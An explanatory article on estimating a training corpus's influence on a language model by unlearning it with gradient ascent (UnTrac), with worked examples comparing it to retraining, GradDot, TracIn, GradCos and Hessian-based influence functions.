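# Estimating a training dataset's influence on a language model by unlearning it with gradient ascent

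## What does it mean for a dataset to influence a model's output, and why not simply retrain?

Training data attribution is the study of how much each part of a model's training data contributed to its behaviour. For a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to text, the parts are often whole datasets, such as a crawl of web pages, a collection of novels, or an encyclopedia. Suppose a developer trains a model on eight such datasets and finds that it gives high probability to toxic sentences about minority groups. The developer wants to know which dataset is responsible, to filter it or leave it out next time.

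Isonuma and Titov studied this case on a small scale in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024). They trained a model with 125 million parameters on eight corpora, including web pages, news, novels, forum posts and Wikipedia. Their toxic sentences came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements against minority groups. The direct way to find the responsible corpus is to retrain the model without each corpus in turn and see whether the toxic sentences become less likely, but this takes a full training run per corpus. Another way, which takes less computation, is to start from the finished model and try to make it forget one corpus by running the training procedure in reverse.

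### Loss and gradients

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability, given the tokens before it. The loss on a text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole text, which is a sum over its tokens:

L(x; θ) = −[log p(x₁; θ) + log p(x₂ | x₁; θ) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂; θ) + …]

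Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens, and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.61. A higher loss means the model assigns the text a lower probability. Many programs average the token losses instead of adding them, which changes only the scale.

The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per parameter. Each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, which computes the gradient on a batch of training text and moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent moves them in the direction of the gradient, which raises the loss.

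- Descent: new θ = old θ − η × gradient
- Ascent: new θ = old θ + η × gradient

The learning rate η (eta) sets the size of the step. For a model with only two parameters, a gradient of (2, −1) and a learning rate of 0.01, a descent step changes the parameters by (−0.02, +0.01) and lowers the loss by about 0.05. An ascent step makes the opposite change, (+0.02, −0.01), and raises the loss by about the same amount. The gradient gives the slope only at the current parameters, so both procedures recompute it at every step.

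### Defining influence

For attribution, it is more convenient to define a model's output as the probability it assigns to a test text chosen in advance than as the text it generates. A retrained model would usually answer the same question in different words, leaving no single quantity to compare. The test text may be an answer the model once generated or a set of sentences it never generated, such as those in ToxiGen.

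The influence of a dataset Z on the test text is then a difference between two losses:

influence of Z = L(test text; model trained without Z) − L(test text; model trained on everything)

If the full model has a loss of 60.0 on a toxic sentence and the model trained without Wikipedia has a loss of 60.2, Wikipedia's influence on that sentence is +0.2. The sentence is about 1.22 times as probable under the full model as under the model trained without Wikipedia, since e^0.2 ≈ 1.22. Positive influence means the dataset made the test text more likely, and negative influence means it made the text less likely. Whether a positive influence is desirable depends on the text. For toxic sentences, the developer is looking for the corpus with the largest positive score.

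Some papers subtract in the opposite order. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, use the order above, but they warn that statisticians usually flip the sign because in statistics influence describes the effect of adding data. *GUARD* (2025), a paper on unlearning, subtracts the loss without the point from the loss with all the data. Hammoudeh and Lowd's (2022) survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, uses the same sign as the formula above but describes positive influence as an improvement in some measure of quality, such as a lower loss. This wording can be confusing because a developer would not consider a lower loss on toxic sentences an improvement.

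The definition can also understate influence when datasets overlap. Koh and colleagues point out that a cluster of similar training examples can matter a lot even though removing any one of them changes little, because the others compensate. The same can happen with whole corpora. If two web crawls contain much the same toxic material, leaving out either one may barely change the loss, and both will then get low scores.

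### Two ways to leave a dataset out

Retraining also requires deciding how long to train the second model. Koh and colleagues trained it on all the remaining examples. The length of training didn't matter in their case because they used logistic regression, a simple model that they could fit to its optimum. A language model often makes about one pass over its data, so removing a large dataset also shortens its training. Isonuma and Titov preferred to keep the number of training steps fixed, which means that the second model sees the remaining data more often.

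The difference is easy to calculate from the paper's set-up. The full model trained for 40,000 steps on 8 examples per step, or 320,000 examples of 1,024 tokens each. In one version of the experiment, the corpora had unequal sizes. The last two columns below follow from those sizes if the first kind of retraining makes a single pass over the data.

| Corpus left out | Examples | Share of the data | Steps left, if the new model trains once on the remainder | Passes over the remainder, if it trains for 40,000 steps |
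|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 96,000 | 30% | 28,000 | 1.43 |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 64,000 | 20% | 32,000 | 1.25 |
| CCNewsV2 (news) | 48,000 | 15% | 34,000 | 1.18 |
| BookCorpus (novels) or Stories | 32,000 each | 10% each | 36,000 | 1.11 |
| Project Gutenberg, HackerNews or Wikipedia | 16,000 each | 5% each | 38,000 | 1.05 |

Without Pile-CC, a single pass over the data ends 12,000 steps early. The resulting model will probably be worse at predicting English in general, including toxic sentences, so Pile-CC will get a high influence score even if its contents have nothing to do with toxicity. In an appendix, Isonuma and Titov computed each corpus's influence on ToxiGen with and without fixing the number of training steps. Large corpora scored as more influential when the new model trained on whatever data remained, but size no longer inflated the scores when the number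 of steps was fixed.

They chose fixed steps because they wanted to know whether the type of text in a dataset matters, and the first method mixes the effects of type and quantity. They were also thinking of a developer who has a set amount of computing power and must choose which data to train on.

Training only on the remaining data is suited to asking what the model would be like if this dataset had never been available and nothing had replaced it, which is a reasonable question if the dataset's owner might withdraw it. Keeping the number of training steps fixed is suited to asking what would happen if the same amount of training had gone into the other datasets. The score then compares this dataset with those others, so a corpus containing some toxic text can get a negative score if the text that replaces it is more toxic.

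Fixing the number of steps has its own drawback, because the model repeats more of the remaining data. Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) note in *LinMix*, a paper on choosing mixtures of training data, that repeating data brings diminishing returns beyond a few passes. This should hardly matter at 1.43 passes. But if one dataset made up 90% of the training data, leaving it out would mean ten passes over the rest, and its score would partly reflect the repetition. Isonuma and Titov also ran the experiment with 40,000 examples in every corpus, so that each removal takes away the same amount of data and neither method favours a corpus for its size.

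On the toxic sentences, retraining gave a fairly clear answer: Pile-CC and BookCorpus had more influence than the other corpora.

### The cost of retraining

Isonuma and Titov used a small model because this ground truth is expensive. Eight datasets require eight training runs in addition to the original, and each run costs more for a larger model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of a 32-billion-parameter model at the Allen Institute for AI. The work took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 GPUs, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining, the stage in which the model learns from large text corpora, took about 47 of those days. Repeating only that stage for eight corpora, one after another, would occupy the same GPUs for just over a year.

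Frontier models cost far more to train. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million, so eight runs would cost about $3.9 billion. One run per dataset may not be enough, because two runs on identical data can produce somewhat different models. Hammoudeh and Lowd recommend averaging over several runs.

Developers who want to choose a good mixture of data face the same problem, and they usually train hundreds of small models on different mixtures and fit a regression that predicts performance from the mixture. Baniecki and colleagues treat this as a form of attribution, in which each domain of the data receives a coefficient for its contribution. The method can take a lot of compute. To choose among 288 domains for a 1-billion-parameter model, they trained 1,024 models of 60 million parameters on 2 billion tokens each. If compute is proportional to parameters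 times tokens, those small models together used nearly four times as much as the target model, which trained on 32 billion tokens. The ratio is lower for larger target models. But the coefficients describe how small models respond to mixtures, so a developer who wants to explain a particular finished model has to assume that it responds in the same way.

Retraining is therefore mostly useful for checking estimates that take less compute, in models small enough to retrain. Researchers usually report how well the estimates agree with the retraining results as a correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation does the same with the numbers' ranks, so it depends only on how well the estimate orders the datasets.

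### From deletion to measurement

Unlearning began as a way to delete data. Privacy law in some places gives people a right to be forgotten, and a model may have memorised what they want removed. In 2021 the Korean chatbot Iruda drew a lawsuit after it revealed people's home addresses and bank account numbers. In 2015, Cao and Yang had already addressed the general problem of making trained systems forget, and much of the later work on neural networks dealt with image classifiers that had to forget a whole class. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, applied unlearning to specific passages in language models. They used gradient ascent to maximise the ordinary training loss on the passages to be forgotten, and counted a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than it reproduced unseen text. With a 2.7-billion-parameter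 model and 32 passages of 200 tokens, this took about 11 passes. A measure of how much of the text an attacker could extract fell from 70.4% to 1.6%, while average accuracy on nine benchmarks fell only from 52.3% to 51.9%. The procedure needed about 3.5 million times less computation than retraining. The smallest model, with 125 million parameters, lost 3.5 points of accuracy. Forgetting 128 passages at once also did substantial damage at every model size, though Jang and colleagues largely avoided this by working through them in groups of 32. However, *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (2024) reports that repeated rounds of unlearning with earlier methods cause significant degradation.

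The saving would be smaller for a whole corpus, because Jang and colleagues unlearned 6,400 tokens at a time, whereas even the smallest corpora in the table above hold about 16 million. Unlearning could also be used to analyze influence. Hammoudeh and Lowd remarked in their survey that researchers could do this without retraining if they had methods to certify that a model has forgotten an example. Gradient ascent doesn't certify forgetting, but it is simple and works on any model that can be trained.

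A developer who uses unlearning to delete text wants everything else in the model to stay the same, so Jang and colleagues counted other changes as damage. They found that the amount of damage depended heavily on the text. Ten passes of gradient ascent on eight patent excerpts lowered a 1.3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 4.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for eight Enron emails. Measuring influence relies on those other changes. Isonuma and Titov unlearn one corpus by gradient ascent and use the rise in loss on the toxic sentences to estimate that corpus's influence. They assume that the rise reflects what the model had learned from the corpus and not just general damage. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) applies the idea to diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, but unlearns the generated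 item instead of the training data.

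## How does gradient ascent on a dataset yield an influence score?

*Unlearning Reveals the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024), another version of the paper introduced above, uses the name UnTrac for its method of scoring datasets by unlearning them. UnTrac needs the finished model, the training data and the test text, but no checkpoints from earlier in training.

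### The procedure

For the eight corpora and the toxic sentences, UnTrac works as follows:

1. Compute the finished model's loss on the toxic sentences.
2. Make a copy of the model.
3. Take a batch of text from one corpus and update the copy by one step of gradient ascent, which raises its loss on that batch. Do the same with the next batch, and continue for a fixed number of steps.
4. Compute the copy's loss on the toxic sentences. The corpus's score is this loss minus the loss from step 1.
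5. Restore the copy to the finished model's parameters, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next corpus.

Restoring the copy keeps the scores separate. Otherwise the score for Wikipedia might include the effects of having already unlearned Pile-CC.

The update at ascent step i is

θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ + ηᵢ ∇L(zᵢ; θᵢ₋₁)

Here θ₀ is the finished model's parameters, θᵢ is the copy's parameters after i steps, zᵢ is the i-th batch from the corpus, ηᵢ is the learning rate at that step, and ∇L(zᵢ; θᵢ₋₁) is the gradient of the loss on that batch. After T steps, the score of dataset Z is

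score(Z) = Σⱼ [L(z′ⱼ; θ_T) − L(z′ⱼ; θ₀)]

where z′ⱼ is the j-th batch of the test text and Σⱼ means the sum over all such batches. This is the definition of influence from the previous section, with the unlearned model in place of the retrained one. The paper prints its formula for the retraining influence with the two losses the other way round, but Isonuma and Titov use the order given here in slides from July 2024.

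The change in test loss over T steps is the sum of the changes at each step. A developer who records the test loss after each step of gradient ascent can therefore get the score for every stopping point up to T from a single run.

The updates use only text from the corpus, and the toxic sentences serve only for measurement, so one unlearned copy can give scores for any number of test texts. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) reuses unlearned models in a similar method for diffusion models. It prepares and keeps one unlearned model for each group of training images, such as an artistic style or a class of object. To attribute a new image, it compares a lower bound on the image's log-probability under the full model and each unlearned model, because the exact value takes too long to compute repeatedly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the method was about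 100 times faster than retraining without each class. Unlike UnTrac's, its unlearning step includes a term that preserves the model's behaviour on the remaining images. But UnTrac could reuse its eight unlearned copies in the same way, for instance on the UnTrac paper's other two test sets, which contain gender-biased sentences and false answers to questions.

### Why ascent can stand in for removal

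The slides illustrate unlearning with the sentence "Masaru lives in the UK". Training raises the probability of "UK" after "Masaru lives in the". Gradient ascent lowers it and raises the probability of other words, such as "Japan" or "US". The toxic sentences' probabilities depend on the same parameters, so their loss changes even though the copy never trains on them.

Isonuma and Titov also give a mathematical reason for using ascent. Training on everything except Z means looking for the parameters that minimise the loss on the remaining datasets. The loss on the remaining datasets is the total loss minus the loss on Z, so the retrained model's parameters are

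θ₋Z = the θ that minimises [L(all datasets; θ) − L(Z; θ)]

Suppose training has minimised the total loss. Small changes to the parameters around θ₀ then barely affect it. The loss on the remaining data is the total loss minus L(Z; θ), so its slope at θ₀ comes only from −L(Z; θ). Lowering −L(Z; θ) means raising the loss on Z, and gradient ascent on Z therefore initially lowers the loss on the remaining data.

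The argument is weaker further from θ₀. As the parameters move away, the total loss starts to rise, and a method that minimised the whole expression would stop where the slopes of the total loss and the loss on Z balance. UnTrac follows only the slope of the loss on Z, so nothing makes it stop there. A language model trained for about one pass also hasn't fully minimised its training loss, so the total loss has some slope even at θ₀, and gradient ascent on Z leaves this slope out from the start.

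### Settings

Isonuma and Titov took gradient ascent from Jang and colleagues, and UnTrac uses the same constant learning rate, 5e-5. It makes one pass over the text to be unlearned, with one training sequence per batch. It doesn't use gradient clipping, a common safeguard that limits the size of the gradient at each step.

The optimiser is Adam, which replaces the gradient in the update rule above with a rescaled version. For each parameter, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient. It divides the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient and multiplies the result by the learning rate. As a result, parameters with large gradients move by similar amounts to parameters with small ones. On the first step, almost every parameter moves up or down by 0.00005. Later steps are usually smaller for a parameter whose gradient keeps changing sign,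 because the positive and negative values cancel in the average. Gradient ascent without this rescaling gave much worse estimates.

Developers who use UnTrac normally have no retraining results to help them choose these settings. Isonuma and Titov had some because they had retrained their small model. They chose the settings using results on the toxic sentences and kept them for all the other experiments. Someone applying UnTrac to a much larger model has to assume that the same settings will work there, or find another way to choose them.

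### Running cost

Isonuma and Titov apply UnTrac to the eight pretraining corpora and to synthetic tasks, such as naming the number that comes after a given number. For the synthetic tasks, they take T5-XL, which already had general language training, and fine-tune it on four tasks at a time.

| | Pretraining corpora | Synthetic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 125 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
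| Text unlearned per dataset | 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens | 256 short examples |
| Ascent steps per dataset | 10,000 | 256 |
| Hardware | One V100 GPU with 16 GB | One A100 GPU with 80 GB |
| Time per dataset | About 4 hours | About 2 minutes |

Eight corpora at four hours each take 32 hours on one GPU. Isonuma and Titov ran the process on four random samples from each corpus to check that the choice of text didn't matter much, for a total of 128 hours.

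Training the original model took 320,000 sequences, so retraining it eight times takes 2.56 million. UnTrac processes 80,000 for one round of scores, or 32 times fewer. The saving in time is probably smaller, because a GPU processes sequences less efficiently one at a time than in batches of eight.

Most of UnTrac's compute savings come from sampling each dataset. A full pass of gradient ascent over all eight corpora would process as much text as the original training run, which for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 would mean roughly another 47 days on 1,024 GPUs. For a large model, UnTrac takes little compute only if a small sample can represent each dataset.

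Sampling 10,000 sequences from each corpus also gives every corpus the same number of ascent steps, so a large corpus doesn't get a higher score just because it takes longer to unlearn. When the corpora have unequal sizes, the sample is about a tenth of Pile-CC but more than half of Wikipedia. The fixed number of ascent steps is consistent with Isonuma and Titov's ground truth, which keeps the number of training steps fixed.

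UnTrac needs as much memory as ordinary training. With Adam, a program stores four numbers for each parameter: the parameter, its gradient and two running averages. At four bytes per number, this comes to 2 GB for the 125-million-parameter model and 48 GB for a 3-billion-parameter model, plus memory for intermediate calculations. A 32-billion-parameter model would need about 512 GB, which requires several GPUs. An organisation that trained the model will usually have this hardware, but someone who can only afford to run it may not.

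### A one-parameter example

The following invented example has a single parameter θ and two training datasets, A and B, so we can work out the result of retraining exactly.

- Loss on dataset A: θ²/2
- Loss on dataset B: (θ − 2)²/2
- Loss on the test text: θ²/2

The loss on A is lowest at θ = 0, and the loss on B is lowest at θ = 2. Training on both datasets gives θ = 1, where the sum of their losses is lowest. The test loss there is 0.5.

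Retraining without A gives θ = 2 and a test loss of 2, so A's influence is 2 − 0.5 = +1.5, which means A made the test text more likely. Retraining without B gives θ = 0 and a test loss of 0, so B's influence is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which means B made it less likely.

Now suppose retraining is too expensive, so the developer uses plain gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1. The gradient of the loss on A is θ, so each step of ascent on A multiplies θ by 1.1. The gradient of the loss on B is θ − 2, which is −1 at the start. Each step of ascent on B therefore lowers θ and multiplies its distance from 2 by 1.1.

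| Ascent steps | θ after unlearning A | Score of A | θ after unlearning B | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | +0.105 | 0.90 | −0.095 |
| 3 | 1.33 | +0.386 | 0.67 | −0.276 |
| 7 | 1.95 | +1.40 | 0.05 | −0.50 |
| 12 | 3.14 | +4.42 | −1.14 | +0.15 |
| 20 | 6.73 | +22.1 | −4.73 | +10.7 |
| Result of retraining | 2 | +1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

After one step, both scores have the right sign but are far too small. They are also almost equal in size, although A's true influence is three times as large as B's. After seven steps, both scores are close to the results of retraining. After twelve, B's score has the wrong sign, and after twenty it is +10.7. A developer who stopped there would conclude that B had made the test text much more likely, when it had actually made it less likely.

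The score of B changes sign because ascent on B moves θ down to 0, where the test loss is lowest, and then below it. By θ = −4.73, the model has a high loss on A, on B and on the test text. The rise in test loss at that point comes from damage to the model and does not measure what the model had learned from B.

In the same example, ascent on A speeds up as θ approaches 2, whereas retraining without A would slow down and stop there. Retraining without A means minimising the loss on B, whose slope shrinks in size from 0.5 at θ = 1.5 to zero at θ = 2. Over the same range, the slope of the loss on A grows from 1.5 to 2.

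Adam would slow this but not prevent it. If every step had a fixed length of 0.1, which is roughly how Adam behaves, ten steps would give exactly the right scores. Twenty steps would give +4.0 for A and 0 for B, and thirty would give +7.5 for A and +1.5 for B.

### No natural stopping point

Ordinary training slows down as the model gets better at predicting its training text. It pushes up the model's raw score for a token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so the push is small when p is 0.9 and 1 − p is only 0.1. Gradient ascent pushes the score down with the same strength, so the push grows as the token becomes less likely, with 1 − p reaching 0.99 when p falls to 0.01.

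The loss has no upper limit, because −log p keeps growing as the probability p approaches zero. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), a paper on unlearning in language models, uses this to explain why plain gradient ascent never converges. In its experiments, the loss on the text the model was supposed to retain exploded within tens of steps, and the model eventually produced noise. The paper therefore leaves gradient ascent out of its main comparison of 14 unlearning methods.

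Jang and colleagues avoided the problem by stopping once the model met their test for forgetting. They put all 32 passages in one batch, so each pass was a single update, and a 125-million-parameter model needed about 17 updates on average. UnTrac makes 10,000 updates for each pretraining corpus at the same learning rate. The two procedures aren't directly comparable, since UnTrac uses each sequence only once and unlearns much more text. Still, it probably continues well past the point at which Jang and colleagues would have stopped.

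A stopping rule for attribution would also need to handle datasets that require different amounts of unlearning. In the one-parameter example, seven steps work well for both datasets only because their losses have the same shape. Suppose instead that the loss on B is three times as steep, 3(θ − 2)²/2, with everything else unchanged. Training on both datasets now gives θ = 1.5, and retraining gives an influence of +0.875 for A and −1.125 for B. Plain ascent with a step size of 0.1 comes closest to these values after three steps for A and five steps for B. After ten steps, the scores are +6.4 for A and +10.8 for B, which are far too large and in the wrong order.

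If every step had the same length, A would stay ahead of B in this example however long the ascent continued. This may partly explain why UnTrac works better with Adam than with plain gradient ascent, though a model with millions of parameters can behave differently from a model with one.

Some theoretical work suggests that ascent can come very close to retraining if the step size is right. In *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025) study removing a single training example from simple classifiers. For linear models, they prove that one ascent step of a suitable size gives nearly the same model as retraining. For two-layer networks, they prove that the step gives a model close to one that at least approximately meets the conditions a retrained network would have to meet.

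The original one-parameter example behaves the same way, since a single step of size 1 moves θ from 1 to exactly 2 for A and 0 for B. But in the version with the steeper loss, the right step size is 1/3 for A and 1 for B. The right size depends on how sharply the loss on the remaining data curves, which UnTrac doesn't measure. The proofs also assume that the training examples have little in common, which describes text corpora poorly because they share most of their vocabulary and grammar.

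Ascent can also need far more than one step. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) constructs a small model in which ascent eventually reaches the same balance of features as retraining, but can take nearly as long.

### Using the scores to rank datasets

The size of an UnTrac score depends on when the ascent stops, so it doesn't reliably predict what retraining without the corpus would show. A corpus that scored +3 might have scored +30 with a higher learning rate or a longer run.

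The score's sign is not reliable either, because long runs of ascent tend to make a model worse at predicting text in general. This can give every dataset a positive score, including datasets that made the test text less likely.

It is safer to compare the scores of different datasets. General damage doesn't change their ranking if it raises the test loss by the same amount for every dataset. In the original one-parameter example, A ranks above B after any number of steps, even though B's score has the wrong sign from the twelfth step on. A fair comparison uses the same learning rate, batch size, number of steps and test text for every dataset. A longer test text produces larger scores simply because the formula adds up more losses.

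Isonuma and Titov judge UnTrac by how well its scores correlate with the retraining results. Adding a constant to all the scores or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change this correlation. For the synthetic tasks, they rescale each method's scores to have an average of zero. A negative score in those results means that a task has less influence than the average of the four, but training on that task may still have made the test text more likely.

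Ranking doesn't help when unlearning damages the model by different amounts for different datasets, as happened when Jang and colleagues unlearned patent excerpts and emails. A corpus whose removal does a lot of general damage could then rank above one that had more influence on the test text. Tracking the test loss during ascent provides a partial check. If two corpora keep swapping ranks as the number of steps increases, their order depends on an arbitrary stopping point. In the synthetic experiments, the two tasks that resembled the test task scored higher than the other two throughout the run. But a stable order can still be wrong if unlearning one corpus does more general damage from the start.

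## How is unlearning related to gradient similarity and influence functions?

Several older attribution methods also compute scores from a finished model's gradients, but without updating the model. Isonuma and Titov argue that three of them (GradDot, GradCos and Hessian-based influence functions) are special cases of UnTrac with a single gradient ascent step. This is true of GradDot and influence functions, but only loosely true of GradCos.

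### One step of plain ascent

Suppose a single batch contains all the text in dataset Z, and a developer takes one small step of gradient ascent on it. The change in the test loss is then approximately

L(test text; θ₁) − L(test text; θ₀) ≈ ∇L(test text; θ₀) · (θ₁ − θ₀)

The dot product on the right multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. This is a first-order approximation, which treats the test loss as a straight line near θ₀. Plain ascent moves the parameters by η∇L(Z; θ₀), so

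score(Z) ≈ η ∇L(test text; θ₀) · ∇L(Z; θ₀)

GradDot is this dot product of the two gradients, usually without the learning rate. If the test gradient is (3, 1) and the gradient on Z is (2, −1), GradDot is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. One gradient ascent step on Z with a learning rate of 0.01 would raise the test loss by about 0.05. A positive GradDot means that raising the loss on Z also raises the loss on the test text, at least at first.

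GradDot needs only one gradient for each dataset and one for the test text, and it doesn't require choosing a stopping point. But it measures only the slope at the finished model. In the one-parameter example from the previous section, the finished model is at θ = 1, where the gradient is 1 on the test text, 1 on A and −1 on B. GradDot is +1 for A and −1 for B, whereas retraining gives +1.5 and −0.5.

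The two GradDot scores had to be equal and opposite because, when training has minimised the total loss, the gradients of all the datasets add up to zero, and so do their GradDot scores. The true influences don't have to add up to zero, and in the example they add up to +1.

### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) adds up dot products like these over the course of training. Its method, TracIn, starts from an ideal definition in which an example's influence is the sum of the falls in test loss each time training uses that example. The influences of all the examples then add up to exactly the total fall in test loss between the start and end of training.

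This would require choosing the test text before training. It also works only if training uses one example at a time, since a batch's effect doesn't divide neatly among its members. Pruthi and colleagues therefore replace each fall with its first-order approximation and evaluate it only at saved checkpoints:

TracIn(Z) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(Z; θₜ) · ∇L(test text; θₜ)

Here θₜ is the model's parameters at checkpoint t. The formula assumes that, between checkpoints, training uses each example once and keeps the learning rate constant. For single steps in an image classifier with 240,000 parameters, the changes in loss predicted by the first-order approximation had a Pearson correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes.

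With only the last checkpoint, TracIn is GradDot multiplied by the learning rate. This version is common because it takes less computation, but Pruthi and colleagues found that scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than scores from the last checkpoint did. The loss flattens late in training, so the gradients become small.

Like TracIn's score, UnTrac's is a sum of small changes in the test loss, and with plain gradient ascent each change is roughly the learning rate times the dot product of the training and test gradients. However, TracIn computes these gradients at parameter values from training, while UnTrac uses values reached during unlearning. Gradient ascent doesn't reverse the path that training took, so the model probably never had most of these values before.

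TracIn also credits each near-copy of a text with the reductions in loss it produced, whereas retraining can give every copy a low score. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage of TracIn.

### Adam and GradCos

Some unusual training examples have very large gradients, which can give them large GradDot scores for almost any test text. GradCos corrects for this by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. This score lies between −1 and 1.

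Isonuma and Titov state that one step of UnTrac corresponds to GradCos if the optimiser is Adam or RMSProp, a similar optimiser that rescales gradients without averaging them over time. In their derivation, the update is the gradient divided by its length. But the algorithm in *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) applies every operation to each parameter separately. On the first step, its two running averages, once corrected for starting at zero, equal the gradient and its square. Adam therefore divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's absolute value, which leaves only the sign.

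For a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, the methods give different updates:

| Method | Update, divided by the learning rate |
|---|---|
| Plain ascent | (3, 4) |
| Division by the gradient's length | (0.6, 0.8) |
| First step of Adam | (1, 1) |

Dividing the gradient by its length keeps its direction, while Adam changes the direction. RMSProp's first step also points along (1, 1), but with the setting that Isonuma and Titov used, it is ten times as long as Adam's. This is because RMSProp doesn't correct its running average for starting at zero.

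The directions (3, 4) and (1, 1) are about 8 degrees apart, but that is enough to change a score's sign. If the test gradient is (5, −4), its dot product with (3, 4) is 15 − 16 = −1, so GradDot and GradCos are both negative. Adam's step along (1, 1) raises the test loss by about 5 − 4 = 1 times the learning rate, so one step of UnTrac gives a positive score. Adam can turn a gradient much further, by about 44 degrees for (100, 1).

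When unlearning by gradient ascent, Adam's first step is a reversed step of sign gradient descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. *Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials* (2026) notes that Adam is identical to sign gradient descent when its running averages exclude earlier steps. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) treats raw gradients, gradients scaled to length one and Adam-adjusted gradients as three ways to represent a text.

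Multiplying a dataset's gradient by ten changes neither GradCos nor the result of one step of Adam, so a dataset can't get a high score with either method just because its gradient is large.

Isonuma and Titov suggest that the older methods match retraining less well than UnTrac because one step is often too few to trace a dataset's influence. UnTrac did poorly after a single step, but it also did poorly after many steps of plain gradient ascent, so the optimiser seems to matter too. The optimisers are hard to compare because they all used the same learning rate, 0.00005. When Adam moves all 125 million parameters by that amount, the step has a length of about 0.56. A plain gradient step would be that long only if the gradient had a length of about 11,000. Plain ascent may therefore have stayed close to the finished model, where its scores would resemble GradDot's.

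### What curvature adds

Influence functions come from statistics, where they estimate how a fitted model would change if some of its data had less weight. They use the Hessian, a table with one entry for each pair of parameters. Each entry is the rate at which the gradient for one parameter changes as the other parameter increases. For a model with one parameter, the Hessian is a single number, the curvature of the loss. The higher the curvature, the more a small move away from the minimum raises the loss.

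Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, written H⁻¹, which for one parameter just means dividing by the curvature. A Newton step is long in directions where the loss is flat and short where it is steep. If the single step of ascent on Z is a Newton step, then θ₁ − θ₀ = H⁻¹∇L(Z; θ₀), and the first-order approximation becomes

score(Z) ≈ ∇L(test text; θ₀) · H⁻¹∇L(Z; θ₀)

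This is the Hessian-based influence function, where H is the Hessian of the total training loss. It is usually derived without unlearning, by starting at the minimum of the total loss, θ₀, where the gradient is zero, and lowering the weight of Z from 1 to 1 − ε. The gradient at θ₀ is then −ε∇L(Z; θ₀), so θ₀ is no longer the minimum. Moving the parameters by εH⁻¹∇L(Z; θ₀) brings the gradient back to about zero. This is accurate for a very small ε, and the influence function assumes the parameters keep moving at the same rate until ε = 1, when Z has no weight left.

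The one-parameter example shows the error in this assumption. A and B each have a curvature of 1, so the full Hessian is 2. The gradient on A at θ = 1 is 1, so a Newton step with the full Hessian moves θ by 1/2, to 1.5. Retraining without A gives θ = 2. The step is too short because the loss without A has a curvature of only 1. Dividing the gradient by this curvature instead moves θ by 1, to exactly 2.

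The table also includes the second version of the example, in which the loss on B is three times as steep.

| | Equal curvature, A removed | Equal curvature, B removed | B steeper, A removed | B steeper, B removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Newton step, Hessian of all the data | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.875 | 1.125 |
| Newton step, Hessian of the remaining data | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
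| Retraining | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In the steeper version, the best step sizes for plain ascent were 1/3 for A and 1 for B. Each is 1 divided by the curvature of the remaining data, which is 3 when A is removed and 1 when B is removed.

A Newton step with the Hessian of the remaining data is exact when the loss is quadratic, as it is here. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) compare it with the influence function for logistic regression. They prove that the Newton step is much closer to retraining than the influence function is when the model has many more parameters than there are removed examples. Their proof assumes that the number of removed examples is much smaller than the square root of the total. Isonuma and Titov's model was trained on 320,000 sequences, whose square root is about 566. Even the smallest corpora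 have 16,000 sequences, so removing one doesn't meet this assumption. Rubinstein and Hopkins don't expect the pattern to change abruptly for larger removals.

The influence function is still more common because it can reuse the same inverse Hessian for every removal, whereas the more accurate step needs a new one each time. It may also be good enough for ranking. Koh and colleagues removed groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data from logistic regression models. The influence function usually underestimated the effects, sometimes by a lot, but it ordered the groups almost correctly, with Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the ranking fails.

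For language models, even one Hessian is too large to compute. For a model with 125 million parameters, it would have about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ entries and take up 62 petabytes at four bytes each. Programs instead approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient. Isonuma and Titov tried two such methods. LiSSA adds up the first terms of a series, and Arnoldi iteration keeps only the directions in which the loss curves most. They estimated the Hessian from 256 training examples, and for the 125-million-parameter model they kept 100 directions in Arnoldi iteration.

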